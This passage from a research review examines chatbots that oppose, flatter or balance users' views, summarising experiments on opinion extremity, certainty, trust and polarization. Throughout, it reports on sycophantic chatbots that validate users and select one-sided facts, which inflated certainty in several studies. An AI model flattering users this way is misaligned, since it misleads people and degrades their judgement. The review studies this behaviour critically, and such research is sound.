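On average, people liked the arguments of the switching agent without gestures least, found its dialogue most unpleasant and were least absorbed in it. This is the clearest sign in either study that overriding requests makes the experience worse for users, although only some of the differences from the static interest policy were statistically significant. The largest difference was in ratings of whether the arguments fitted the user's preferences, which averaged 2.00 for the switching agent and 3.53 for the interest policy. This is unsurprising because the switching agent deliberately set those preferences aside.

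Gestures closed much of this gap. On the combined rating of the arguments, the switching agent scored 0.70 points below the interest policy without gestures and 0.36 points below it with them. For focused attention, the gap shrank from 0.60 to 0.04. Gestures also raised the interest policy's ratings, by 0.84 points on the combined measure. The switching agent improved more, but a rough calculation from the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.24 for the extra improvement, so it may be due to chance. The study gives much better evidence that people prefer an animated figure that gestures, whichever policy it uses, than that gestures are especially useful when an agent disagrees with people.

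Gestures also affected how people rated the arguments. Relevance ratings for the switching agent's arguments rose from 2.64 to 3.93, although the agent selected them by the same rule and the gestures were unrelated to their content. This looks like the peripheral processing that the elaboration likelihood model describes. People did not rate the information as significantly truer or more complete when the figure gestured, which is reassuring. But designers who want users to examine arguments should be cautious about adding gestures, because they may keep people listening without making them think harder.

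The data do not support the researchers' conclusion that gestures do not manipulate users, which they based on finding no significant difference in opinion or trust between the groups. A comparison between groups of about 14 people can reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that two groups are the same. Trust averaged about 3.2 with gestures and 2.8 without, a difference that approaches significance if the two policies are combined. The choice of policy seems to have mattered less, with averages of 2.9 for the switching agent and 3.0 for the interest policy. The study found no loss of trust from switching sides, but it did not rule one out.

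### Three changes at once

Even where the two policies clearly produced different results, the studies cannot show which part of the switching rule was responsible, because the switching agent could change the subtopic as well as the side of the argument. The interest policy also changed subtopics, but to ones users seemed to like. Someone who asked the switching agent for another argument about religion might get an opposing argument about children. If that person later became more curious or changed their mind, the cause might be the opposing view, the new subject or the variety.

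The switching agent also explained its overrides, and the explanation may have had a separate effect. A reminder that there is another side could prompt people to ask for it even if the agent granted every request.

The choice of topic also limits the results. Aicher and colleagues chose the marriage debate partly because they expected more pressing social questions to provoke strong emotions and biases, which would have made the effect of gestures harder to isolate. That was sensible for a study of gestures, but people with strong opinions are the most likely to dismiss opposing arguments, and neither study shows how they would respond to being overridden on a question such as abortion or immigration.

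Neither study measured how certain participants were. Someone who rated the claim 4 before and after the conversation might have become much less sure of that rating, but the questionnaires would have recorded no change. The researchers also did not test whether participants could explain the opposing case or judge the quality of an argument, and did not contact them again to see whether any change had lasted.

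### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A larger experiment could randomly assign people to five versions of the agent:

| Version | Side of the argument | Choice of subtopic |
|---|---|---|
| Interest policy | As requested | Follows the user's interests |
| New subtopics only | As requested | The agent may broaden it |
| Opposing side only | The agent may switch | Follows the user's interests |
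| Full switching rule | The agent may switch | The agent may broaden it |
| Copied schedule | The agent switches on the same turns as it did for another user | The agent may broaden it |

The copied schedule would test whether adapting the challenges to each person's behaviour adds any benefit. Each person in the copied-schedule group would be paired with someone using the full switching rule. If the agent had overridden the partner's requests on turns 6, 9 and 14, it would give the person on the copied schedule an opposing argument on those same turns, however evenly they had been exploring the two sides. Both groups would receive the same number of challenges, but only the group using the full rule would receive them in response to their own behaviour.

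Within each version, the agent would remind half the participants at set points that there was another side to consider, and use neutral wording with the other half. This would separate the effect of the reminder from the effect of the arguments. With about 64 people per version, or 320 in total, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between any two versions. Detecting smaller effects or correcting for multiple comparisons would require more people. The experiment should also include several topics, some of which people feel strongly about.

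After the main conversation, everyone would explore a new topic with a plain agent that granted every request. If people who had used the switching agent had become more curious about opposing views, they should still ask for more of them than the interest group did. If they had only learned that their requests made little difference, they should soon go back to asking for their own side once their requests worked again. Some might keep asking for both sides to please the researchers, so presenting this part as a separate study would help.

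The researchers would record participants' opinions and certainty separately, before and after the conversation. They would also ask participants to write the best case for each side and to find flaws in arguments of similar quality for and against the claim. Judges who did not know which agent a person had used would score the answers. The researchers would repeat these tests a month later to see whether any effects had lasted.

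If the full switching rule did no better than the copied schedule on these tests, designers could drop the four-part model and have the agent offer an opposing argument every few turns. A better result would be the first direct evidence that measuring how one-sidedly someone explores a question helps an agent decide when to challenge them.

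## Chatbots that disagree throughout: effects on opinion, certainty and enjoyment

An opposing chatbot needs only an instruction to disagree with the user throughout, with no argument tree or switching rule. Because it is so easy to build, some experiments have had over a thousand participants, far more than the laboratory tests of BEA. Several experiments also measured certainty, which the BEA tests did not.

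Most of the experiments follow the same steps:

1. Participants state their view on a question, and often how certain they are of it.
2. The researchers randomly assign each participant to a chatbot. A hidden instruction, called a system prompt, tells the chatbot to oppose the participant, agree with them or present both sides.
3. The participant and the chatbot talk for a few minutes.
4. Participants answer the original questions again and rate the chatbot.

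Some researchers add a control group that talks to a chatbot about something unrelated. People do not always give the same answer twice, so without one it is hard to tell how much of any change in their answers came from the arguments.

Cheng and colleagues found that ordinary language models affirm people more often than other humans do, so a model with no instruction to agree is not necessarily a neutral comparison. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) therefore ran each of their neutral chatbot's replies through the model a second time to remove validating language. To make a challenging version, they inserted a hidden exchange in which the user asks the model to point out contradictions and flaws in their reasoning.

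### Opinion, extremity and certainty

A conversation can change what people think, how extreme their view is and how sure they are of it. *Attitude extremity* is the distance between a person's rating and the neutral midpoint. Suppose four people talk to a chatbot that disagrees with them. Before and after the conversation, they rate their support for gun control (0 to 100, where 50 is neutral) and their certainty (0 to 100).

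| Person | Support | Extremity | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eve | 80, then 70 | 30, then 20 | 90, then 80 |
| Farid | 20, then 30 | 30, then 20 | 90, then 80 |
| Grace | 60, then 40 | 10, then 10 | 50, then 50 |
| Hugo | 80, then 80 | 30, then 30 | 90, then 60 |

Eve and Farid moved in opposite directions, so their average support is 50 both before and after, but their extremity scores show that both became more moderate. Grace changed sides, which her extremity score would not show, and only Hugo's certainty rating changed.

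A fall in any of these numbers is not necessarily an improvement. If the evidence strongly favours Eve's original view, the chatbot has made her judgement worse.

### Three experiments on political opinions

The largest set of experiments on opposing chatbots and political opinion is by Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Across three experiments, 3,285 people held short conversations with chatbots. In the first, 1,083 US participants talked to GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control, one with the model given no special instructions, one with a sycophantic version, and one with an opposing version, which the researchers call "disagreeable". The opposing version was instructed to question participants' beliefs and open them up to other perspectives. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs.

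The second experiment repeated this design with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and three other issues: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third had 1,183 participants and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. In all three experiments, the researchers kept the numbers of Democrats and Republicans roughly equal.

The sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the opposing chatbots did the reverse. According to the effect sizes quoted in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025), the sycophantic chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, while the opposing chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. These changes are small. If extremity is the distance from the middle of a 100-point scale, an opposing chatbot would leave someone who rated gun control at 80 at just under 78. But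 the changes came from one brief conversation on subjects that Americans have argued about for decades. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity.

People enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots more and usually chose them over the opposing ones. They also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the opposing ones as highly biased, although both followed instructions to favour one side.

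A sycophantic chatbot can both supply facts on the user's side and make the user feel validated, and the third experiment separated the two. Some of the sycophantic and opposing chatbots gave facts, and others only agreed or disagreed. The sycophantic chatbots left people with more extreme attitudes than the opposing ones did, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Enjoyment depended mainly on validation. Rathje and colleagues conclude that the choice of facts moves attitudes and that validation makes the conversation pleasant.

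This suggests that designers could build a chatbot that presents opposing facts without being unpleasant. However, the experiment did not test such a chatbot, because none of the four combinations gave people both opposing facts and validation. Finding a difference with facts and none without them is also weaker evidence than directly testing whether facts changed the size of the effect.

Descriptions of these experiments differ on how reliably the opposing chatbots worked. Rathje and colleagues state in their abstract, without qualification, that the chatbots reduced extremity and certainty, and Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, reports the same. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, write only that the specially instructed models "sometimes" shifted attitudes. Both descriptions can be accurate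 because the result depends on the comparison. The opposing chatbot lowered extremity relative to the control group, but when neither chatbot gave facts, the opposing and sycophantic versions had similar effects. Readers could also easily mistake the uninstructed model's null result for a finding about the opposing chatbot.

### Preparing for a discussion with a person

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which chatbots that delivered opposing material made people less selective in what they read and more open to opposing views. Their own experiment examined what happens when people talk to a chatbot and then to a human.

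Eighty-three students each spent about five minutes with a chatbot, discussing whether economic growth can help environmental protection. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, now an old model, and came in three versions. The opposing version disagreed with every view the participant expressed and gave an argument for the other side. The balanced version gave one argument for the participant's view and one against it. The sycophantic version, which the researchers call "reinforcing", always agreed. Participants then discussed the same question in a text chat with a research assistant, who disagreed with them using scripted arguments and gradually worked towards a consensus.

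| Outcome | Opposing | Balanced | Sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who changed their stance | 16 of 27 (59%) | 9 of 29 (31%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |
| Trust in the chatbot, from 1 to 7 (mean) | 4.56 | 5.49 | 5.17 |
| Later replies to the person that showed agreement | 31% | 39% | 49% |
| Later replies to the person that showed disagreement | 14% | 11% | 12% |

The 59% overstates how many people the opposing chatbot won over. Song and colleagues counted a move from "agree" to "not sure" as a change of stance. They also had no control group, and a third of the people whose chatbot always agreed with them changed their stance too. Some of those people may have had second thoughts or answered the question differently the second time. If so, the difference between the groups, 26 to 28 percentage points, is a better estimate of the opposing chatbot's effect.

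Even that estimate is uncertain. The counts give a p-value of about 0.03 for the comparison with the balanced chatbot, which would not be significant after a standard correction for three comparisons. For the comparison with the sycophantic chatbot, the counts give a p-value of about 0.06, and the paper reports the difference as significant in its summary table but not in its results section.

The difference in trust is clearer. The opposing chatbot scored significantly lower than the other two, though still above the middle of the scale. Participants' comments suggest why. Three people found it pushy or rigid, and two complained that it changed its position, one of them saying "it changed its opinion to mine when I questioned it once". This is hard to avoid in a chatbot whose only rule is to disagree with the user, because it has to abandon its view when the user adopts it, which makes it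 look insincere. A chatbot that defended one position throughout would avoid this problem, but it would stop opposing anyone it persuaded.

In the later discussion with a research assistant, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expressed agreement more often than those who had talked to the opposing one. Song and colleagues suggest that people pick up a chatbot's way of talking. However, the statistical test treated 502 exchanges from only 83 people as independent, so a few very agreeable participants could account for much of the difference. More agreement is also not clearly better when the research assistant is reciting a script. Among people with a good impression of the assistant, 68% of those in the opposing group mentioned the quality of the reasoning, while most of those in the other groups mentioned friendliness or similar qualities.

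The topic probably helped the opposing chatbot, because few people build their identity around the relation between growth and the environment. Song and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to politics or religion.

### Three weeks of challenge

In a longer study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be acting unwisely, because a chatbot that simply agrees could do the most harm there.

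People who talked to the challenging chatbot felt less certain of their perspective than those who talked to the sycophantic one. They also felt less understood, found the conversations less helpful, felt worse after them and had weaker intentions to act on the advice. The neutral group did not differ significantly from the sycophantic group in certainty. All the planned comparisons were with the sycophantic group, so they do not establish whether challenging people works better or worse than staying neutral.

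About 84% of people in the chatbot groups completed all 12 sessions, and dropout did not differ significantly between the groups. Unlike ordinary chatbot users, though, participants were paid and received a bonus for finishing. The three chatbots also did not differ in their effect on emotional well-being over the three weeks.

Certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the study, with no sign that repeated conversations increased the effect. Rathje and colleagues found that a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot led people to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy, but Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind after three weeks, compared with the neutral chatbot.

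The longest of these experiments lasted three weeks, and participants were still using the chatbots during that time. Rathje and colleagues measured attitudes before and after a brief conversation, and Song and colleagues' whole procedure took about an hour. None of the experiments tested whether people who became less certain were still less certain a month after their last conversation.

### Why selected evidence makes people more certain

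If one-sided facts make people more certain, it is tempting to blame confirmation bias, but a perfectly rational person can fall into the same trap. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, describe a user who forms a hypothesis from some initial evidence, tells a chatbot about it and receives a new piece of evidence. The user then updates by Bayes' rule:

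p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

Here h is a hypothesis, d₀ is the initial evidence and d₁ is the new evidence. The rule makes a hypothesis more probable if it predicted the new evidence better than its rivals. If the chatbot draws its evidence from the world as it is, repeated updates lead the user towards the truth. A sycophantic chatbot draws evidence that would be typical if the user's hypothesis were true. A user who doesn't realise this grows more and more certain of that hypothesis, whether it is right or wrong. Batista and Griffiths show that, averaged over many such users, the probability of each hypothesis stays the same as before anyone consulted the chatbot, so the group gets no closer to the truth.

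Suppose a user wonders whether school uniforms improve behaviour and considers both answers equally likely. If uniforms work, 60% of the many studies on them are favourable, and if they do not, 40% are. A favourable study picked at random therefore multiplies the odds that uniforms work by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. Three such studies multiply the odds by about 3.4, which raises the user's belief that uniforms work from 50% to 77%.

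But a sycophantic chatbot could have found three favourable studies in either case. Its success in finding them should leave the user at 50%. The same reasoning applies if the user then turns to an opposing chatbot, which finds three unfavourable studies:

| What the user assumes | At the start | After the sycophantic chatbot | After the opposing chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both chatbots picked studies at random | 50% | 77% | 50% |
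| Only the opposing chatbot selected its studies | 50% | 77% | 77% |
| Both chatbots selected their studies | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The user who trusts both chatbots ends up with the right degree of certainty, but only because two equal errors cancel out. If the user suspects only the opposing chatbot, all the unwarranted certainty remains. Rathje and colleagues' participants were close to this second case, since they saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the opposing ones as highly biased. Their attitudes did shift, so they cannot have discounted the opposing facts completely. But anyone who discounts those facts more than the ones from a sycophantic chatbot will find it easier to become one-sided than to recover.

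Evidence selected by a chatbot is still worth considering, even when the user knows it was selected, because its quality is informative. Suppose another user is 75% sure that uniforms work (odds of 3 to 1) and asks an opposing chatbot for the strongest objection it can find. The user thinks the probability that a very strong objection exists is 0.3 if uniforms work and 0.9 if they do not.

- If the chatbot finds a strong objection, the odds become 3 × 0.3 / 0.9 = 1, so the user should drop to 50%.
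- If it finds only a weak one, the odds become 3 × 0.7 / 0.1 = 21, so the user should rise to about 95%.

A user can therefore come away from an opposing chatbot justifiably more certain than before, but only if the chatbot searches well for counterarguments. Kim and colleagues found that language models produce the same few arguments, so a weak objection may mean only that the model missed a better one.

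Batista and Griffiths also tested their analysis on 557 people, using a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. They stated a guess and their confidence in it, received another sequence from a chatbot running on GPT-5.1, and did this again until they had made three guesses. The versions of the chatbot chose their sequences differently:

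| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The chatbot that contradicted people's guesses is the closest to an opposing chatbot. It lowered confidence sharply but did not significantly improve discovery compared with the chatbot that confirmed them. Random sequences worked about twice as well. This may be because a counterexample aimed at one wrong guess does not always rule out similar ones. The sequence 2, 8, 14 refutes "numbers that go up by two" but still fits "even numbers in ascending order", whereas a random sequence such as 40, 6, 12 refutes both. People in the random group were more likely to leave without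 giving a final confidence rating, which may have affected the confidence figures somewhat.

The experiment shows that an opposing chatbot can make people less sure of a wrong belief without making them much more likely to find the right one. However, a number puzzle is very different from a political argument, and nobody's identity depends on its answer.

Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30 that included investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's lean than against it, yet people with opposite leans ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no conversation. Of 249 experts the researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would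 drive participants further apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect chatbots to flatter them and, on average, adjust for it while still learning from the content. Convergence was weaker with a more sycophantic version, as one would expect if its slant exceeded what people were used to. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, perhaps because they had learned what to expect. If this is right, a chatbot that users know is there to disagree should influence them through the strength of its objections, and adding more objections should have little effect.

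### What disagreement costs

In these experiments, the chatbots that did most to unsettle people's views were also the ones people liked or trusted least. Even a milder approach can draw lower ratings. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), which compared chatbots with different personas on everyday tasks, reports a mean respect rating of 3.66 for the objective persona and 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. The odds that a participant's confidence fell were about five times as high with the objective persona as with the ordinary chatbot, but the confidence interval runs from about 2 to 14. Participants exchanged about as many messages with the objective chatbot as with the others, so they did not seem to cut the conversation short.

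People tend to avoid being challenged when they have a choice. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 500 people had short conversations with unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them. The published test statistic implies that 125 and 102 people chose the other two, but not which count belongs to which chatbot, so either 25% or 20% chose the challenging one. Those who picked it were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice, while those who picked the sycophantic one more often said it understood them best. The groups did not differ in how often they cited useful advice.

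A designer could read these figures as a reason to abandon constant disagreement, or as evidence that at least a fifth of users would welcome it. *Designed to Agree* describes a survey in which people said they wanted chatbots to challenge and correct them more. They may mean this but still prefer the agreeable chatbot when a conversation is about their own life.

People also prefer agreement only up to a point. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which was already fairly sycophantic. Designers can probably remove excessive flattery without losing users, even if constant opposition would drive some away.

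Lower trust in a chatbot is sometimes appropriate. Song and colleagues measured trust by asking participants whether the chatbot's advice seemed credible and objective. A chatbot instructed to disagree with everything is not objective, so participants were right to give it a lower score. The sycophantic chatbot was just as one-sided, yet it scored 5.17 out of 7. For someone trying to judge a question well, that misplaced trust is more dangerous than suspicion of the opposing chatbot. Participants trusted the balanced chatbot most. It changed fewer minds than the opposing one, which is a drawback only if the aim is to change minds.

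Averages may also hide people who react badly. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) describes 336 people who talked to chatbots that tried to persuade them from a particular political standpoint. The chatbots influenced attitudes overall. After reading the conversations, the researchers concluded that people with moderate views who were open to other arguments seemed easier to convince, while those with more extreme views sometimes became entrenched when the chatbot disagreed with them. This exploratory finding is compatible with the small average fall in extremity that Rathje and colleagues measured, because an opposing chatbot could make most people slightly more moderate while hardening the views of a few who began at the extremes.

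## How the challenge is put: speaker, tone and who does the arguing

An agent can make the same objection to a user's view in very different ways. Suppose a user thinks every voter should be free to vote by post. One objection is that election offices reject some postal ballots because they arrive late or lack a signature, so some people who think they have voted have not. Here is that objection in seven forms:

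| Form | What the agent might write |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | Election offices reject some postal ballots because they arrive late or lack a signature. Some people who think they have voted have not. |
| Speaker from the user's party | I'm a Democrat too, but I disagree with most of our party on this. Some postal ballots arrive late or lack a signature, and those people think they have voted. |
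| Speaker from the other party | As a Republican, I'm against this. Some postal ballots arrive late or lack a signature, and those people think they have voted. |
| Persuasive tone | You want voting to be easy, and postal ballots do help with that. I worry about the ones that arrive late or lack a signature, because those voters lose their say without knowing it. |
| Combative tone | You call that making voting easier? Offices throw out ballots that arrive late or lack a signature. You're defending a system that lets people think they've voted when they haven't. |
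| The user does the arguing | Imagine you had to oppose postal voting in a debate. What could go wrong between filling in a ballot and counting it? |
| Socratic question | You said postal voting gives more people a say. What has to happen to a ballot after someone posts it for that to be true? |

These forms may affect the user's opinion on the issue, their warmth towards people who disagree, or both. One user might come to doubt postal voting but still despise its opponents, while another might keep supporting it but decide that the opponents have a reasonable worry. Much of the research on delivery comes from studies of political polarization, which often measure warmth. An agent meant to reduce one-sided belief has to change how people judge the issue, so greater warmth alone does not show that it has worked.

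### An objection from one's own side

A Democrat can dismiss a Republican's objection to postal voting as partisan, but the same objection is harder to dismiss when it comes from another Democrat. One explanation is that people judge a speaker who fits a familiar type as a member of that group, and pay more attention to the individual when the speaker does not fit. People may also learn from an unexpected objection that their own side is less united than they thought.

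In ordinary conversation, a speaker's party and opinions usually go together, so researchers cannot easily tell which affects the listener. But they can give a chatbot any combination of party and opinions. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, with 1,983 US adults who identified as Democrats or Republicans. Each participant chose a political issue that mattered to them and described their position. A GPT-4.1 chatbot then spoke as a member of their own party or the other party, and either agreed or disagreed with them, for up to four exchanges.

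Before and after the conversation, participants rated their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100 and estimated how far each party would agree with their position. At the start, they were about 47 points warmer towards their own party than towards the other. This gap is called *affective polarization*. The researchers compared the other three groups with people whose own-party chatbot agreed with them, because most political conversation is of that kind:

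| Difference from an own-party chatbot that agreed | Own party, disagreed | Other party, disagreed | Other party, agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards own party (0 to 100) | −2.3 | about −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Warmth towards the other party (0 to 100) | about +0.9 | +2.3 | +4.3 |
| Gap in warmth | −3.1 | −3.0 | −5.3 |
| Perceived gap between the parties on the issue (0 to 100) | −4.6 | about −0.9 | −9.6 |
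| Satisfaction with the conversation (1 to 5) | −0.80 | −0.71 | −0.28 |

The figures marked "about" follow from the other published estimates. None of the chatbots made participants' own positions significantly more or less extreme.

An agent that argues the other side has to disagree, so the two chatbots that disagreed are the ones to compare. Both narrowed the gap in warmth by about three points. The other party's chatbot did so mainly by making people warmer towards their opponents, and the own-party chatbot mainly by making them cooler towards their own side. Both changes improve the polarization score equally, but liking their own side less does not make people fairer to their opponents.

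The own-party chatbot had a larger effect on how people saw the debate. Its users placed themselves about 5 points further from their own party on the issue than the comparison group did. In a second survey of 1,627 participants at least four weeks later, the difference was about 4 points and was the only effect still significant after correction for multiple tests. Users who know their own side is divided might find it easier to change their minds, but the second survey still showed no sign that they had.

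The chatbot that narrowed the gap most spoke for the other party, agreed with the participant and gave no opposing arguments. A designer who wants users to think better of their opponents could learn from it, but it would not teach users the case against postal voting.

Many participants also did not notice that the chatbot disagreed with them. When asked whether it had mostly agreed or disagreed with them, 46% of people with the disagreeing own-party chatbot and 37% of those with the disagreeing other-party chatbot did not say it had disagreed. Kim and colleagues had instructed the chatbots to stay civil, and they suggest that the respectful tone made the opposition less obvious. An agent could avoid this by stating plainly that it disagrees before giving its reasons.

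Among people who correctly identified the chatbot's stance, the own-party chatbot still narrowed the gap in warmth by 3.1 points. The other party's disagreeing chatbot narrowed it by 1.8 points, a reduction that was no longer statistically significant. The own-party chatbot may also have moderated these people's opinions slightly (p = 0.07). But people who notice disagreement may differ from those who don't, so this comparison is more open to bias than one that includes everyone who was randomly assigned.

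Disagreement from one's own side had a significant effect among Democrats but not Republicans, and on contentious subjects such as abortion but not on the economy. Because every participant discussed politics with a chatbot, the experiment cannot show whether the disagreeing chatbots narrowed the gap in warmth or the agreeing own-party chatbot widened it.

Disagreement lowered satisfaction by about the same amount whichever party the chatbot spoke for, and trust in AI fell as well. However, when the chatbot disagreed, people wrote longer replies that engaged more closely with its messages, especially when it spoke for the other party. They may have been examining the argument or defending themselves against it.

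A chatbot can also speak for the other side without contesting the user's view. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports five preregistered studies with 3,960 US partisans. In one, 500 people spent ten minutes with a chatbot that played a typical member of the other party, learning how that party thinks about environmental policy. Their warmth towards the party rose by 4.3 points, and their guesses about its members' attitudes became more accurate. The chatbots expressed more extreme positions than real party members hold, but Democrats' beliefs about Republicans had been even less accurate.

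These conversations were also easier to accept. In another study, participants were willing to spend nearly ten minutes thinking about their own death to avoid three minutes discussing immigration with a person from the other party, but only about five minutes to avoid discussing it with a chatbot. In a further study, 67% of those who had talked to an other-party chatbot then chose a real conversation with an opponent over three minutes of thinking about death, compared with 61% of those who had discussed cats and dogs.

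Among 1,104 Democrats, those who had talked to the Republican chatbot were 0.46 standard deviations warmer towards Republicans than a control group immediately afterwards, but only 0.05 warmer a week later. Lira Luttges and colleagues also analysed what the chatbots wrote, and found that the party chatbots differed from the control chatbots more in the information they gave than in their friendliness. This fits Rathje and colleagues' findings on facts and attitudes, although the facts here were about opponents rather than the issue.

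### Persuasive and combative styles

In 2024, Thitaree Tanprasert and colleagues made an early attempt to separate a chatbot's tone from its identity. 류 (2024) summarised their experiment for a laboratory seminar in *Debate Chatbots to Facilitate Critical Thinking on YouTube*. Thirty-six US participants watched videos about whether online meetings are better than meeting in person and whether people should tip. The presenter took the participant's side, and the participant then debated a chatbot that took the opposite side.

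For one question, the chatbot's profile matched the participant's ethnicity and gender, and for the other it did not. In half of the design, the chatbot used a *persuasive* style, explaining the advantages of its position while showing that it understood the participant's. In the other half, it used an *eristic* style, which means arguing to win. It attacked relentlessly and stressed every difference of opinion.

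Participants reported reconsidering their reasoning with both styles. They thought critically mainly when judging how strong the persuasive chatbot's arguments were, or when strengthening their own arguments against the eristic chatbot. This resembles Paul's distinction between strong and weak critical thinking, since people attacked by the eristic chatbot worked hard but mostly to defend their own position. Participants also liked the eristic chatbot less, and some thought it was arguing for the sake of arguing.

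The chatbot's identity affected only some kinds of critical thinking, most of all self-regulation, which includes checking one's own biases and assumptions. A persuasive chatbot of a different ethnicity or gender was the most effective combination for self-regulation. The experiments defined a side differently, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the idea that people listen best to their own side. People have expectations about a fellow party member's view on postal voting, but few about what someone of their own gender thinks of tipping, so they are hardly surprised when that person disagrees.

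Neither style nor identity had a significant direct effect on participants' positions, although some individuals changed their views. One became less opposed to the claim about meetings, and another went from agreeing with the claim about tipping to slightly disagreeing after the chatbot raised fair wages. Others became surer of their original view because the chatbot repeated itself or offered nothing new. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on opinion. It also had participants rate their own critical thinking and had no group without a chatbot, so it is better evidence of how the styles differ than of whether debating a chatbot improves thinking.

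Researchers have since considered how long a chatbot should keep pushing back. *Exploring Learners' Expectations and Engagement When Collaborating with Constructively Controversial Peer Agents* (Tanprasert, Kim and colleagues, 2026) draws on *constructive controversy*, a teaching method in which people with opposing views work towards a shared goal. The method is meant to keep the challenge of a debate without the competition. Its rules include distinguishing the two perspectives before combining them and changing one's position when the evidence is good enough.

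In one study, 144 undergraduates prepared arguments for a debate with two versions of a language-model partner. One version was given only a preset conflict and a common goal, while the researchers' system continually steered the other to follow the rules of skilled disagreement. Students who valued control liked the loosely instructed version because it stopped pushing back when they asked. Those who wanted an intellectual challenge preferred the version that kept to the rules and said it stimulated their creativity.

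This makes it hard to choose a single tone for everyone. An agent could let users decide how strongly it challenges them, but the users most likely to turn the setting down may be the ones who have heard least of the other side. Explaining the design did not solve the problem either. Students who knew how the agent was supposed to behave rated its abilities lower, although the researchers had thought that disclosure might make contradiction more acceptable because users would recognise the agent as a devil's advocate.

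In the 2025 thesis *Agent persona design for engagement in virtual dialogic learning environments*, which covers both projects, Tanprasert warns that people respond differently to the same trait in a person and in an AI agent. Designers therefore cannot simply copy what works for human debaters. The BEA study of gestures also suggested that a more appealing delivery does not necessarily make people think harder.

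### Making the user argue the other side

In all these designs, the agent supplies the objections, but it could instead ask the user to produce them. *Self-persuasion* is a change of attitude that comes from arguments people generate themselves. A supporter of postal voting who argues against it has to look for reasons that seem plausible to them, work out how those reasons fit together and put them into their own words. Earlier research found that self-persuasion tends to be stronger and last longer than attitude change produced by someone else's arguments, although the advantage shrinks when good arguments are hard to think of.

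Teachers have used the same idea in classroom debates. In several studies, students who argued against their own position became less polarized. Students who argue for their own position risk becoming entrenched. If this also held for debates with chatbots, the best agent might defend the user's view and have the user argue against it.

*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 527 US participants. The researchers randomly assigned 469 people to argue with a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 and 58 to write an essay alone. Within each group, some participants argued for their own view on a political issue and others argued against it. The first session's issues included postal voting and trade unions.

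The chatbot always argued against the side assigned to the participant. A supporter of postal voting who was assigned to argue for it therefore faced objections, as with an ordinary opposing chatbot. A supporter assigned to argue against it had to come up with the objections while the chatbot defended postal voting.

The researchers also gave the chatbot two styles. In a debate, it opened with phrases such as "No offense, but..." and kept trying to win. In a discussion, it asked participants to help it see what it was missing and looked for common ground, though it did not have to compromise. Half of the chatbot conversations also came with a possible £1 bonus. The bonus made no difference to the gap in how favourably people rated the two sides. The median conversation lasted about 16 minutes.

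Immediately afterwards, arguing for one's own view worked better than arguing against it. It did more to narrow the difference between how favourably people rated those who agreed with them and those who disagreed (d = 0.21), and it moved their opinions further towards the other side (d = 0.20). Here d is a difference in standard deviations, and 0.2 is usually considered small. The comparison with essays shows where the chatbot helped:

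| Outcome after the first task | Arguing for one's own view: chatbot compared with essay | Arguing against one's own view: chatbot compared with essay |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in ratings of the two sides | Possibly narrowed more (d = 0.33, p = 0.058) | No clear difference (d = 0.08, p = 0.68) |
| Opinion on the issue | Moved further to the other side (d = 0.43, p = 0.017) | No clear difference |
| Understanding of the other side's perspective | Higher (d = 0.74, p < 0.001) | Lower (d = 0.53, p = 0.024) |

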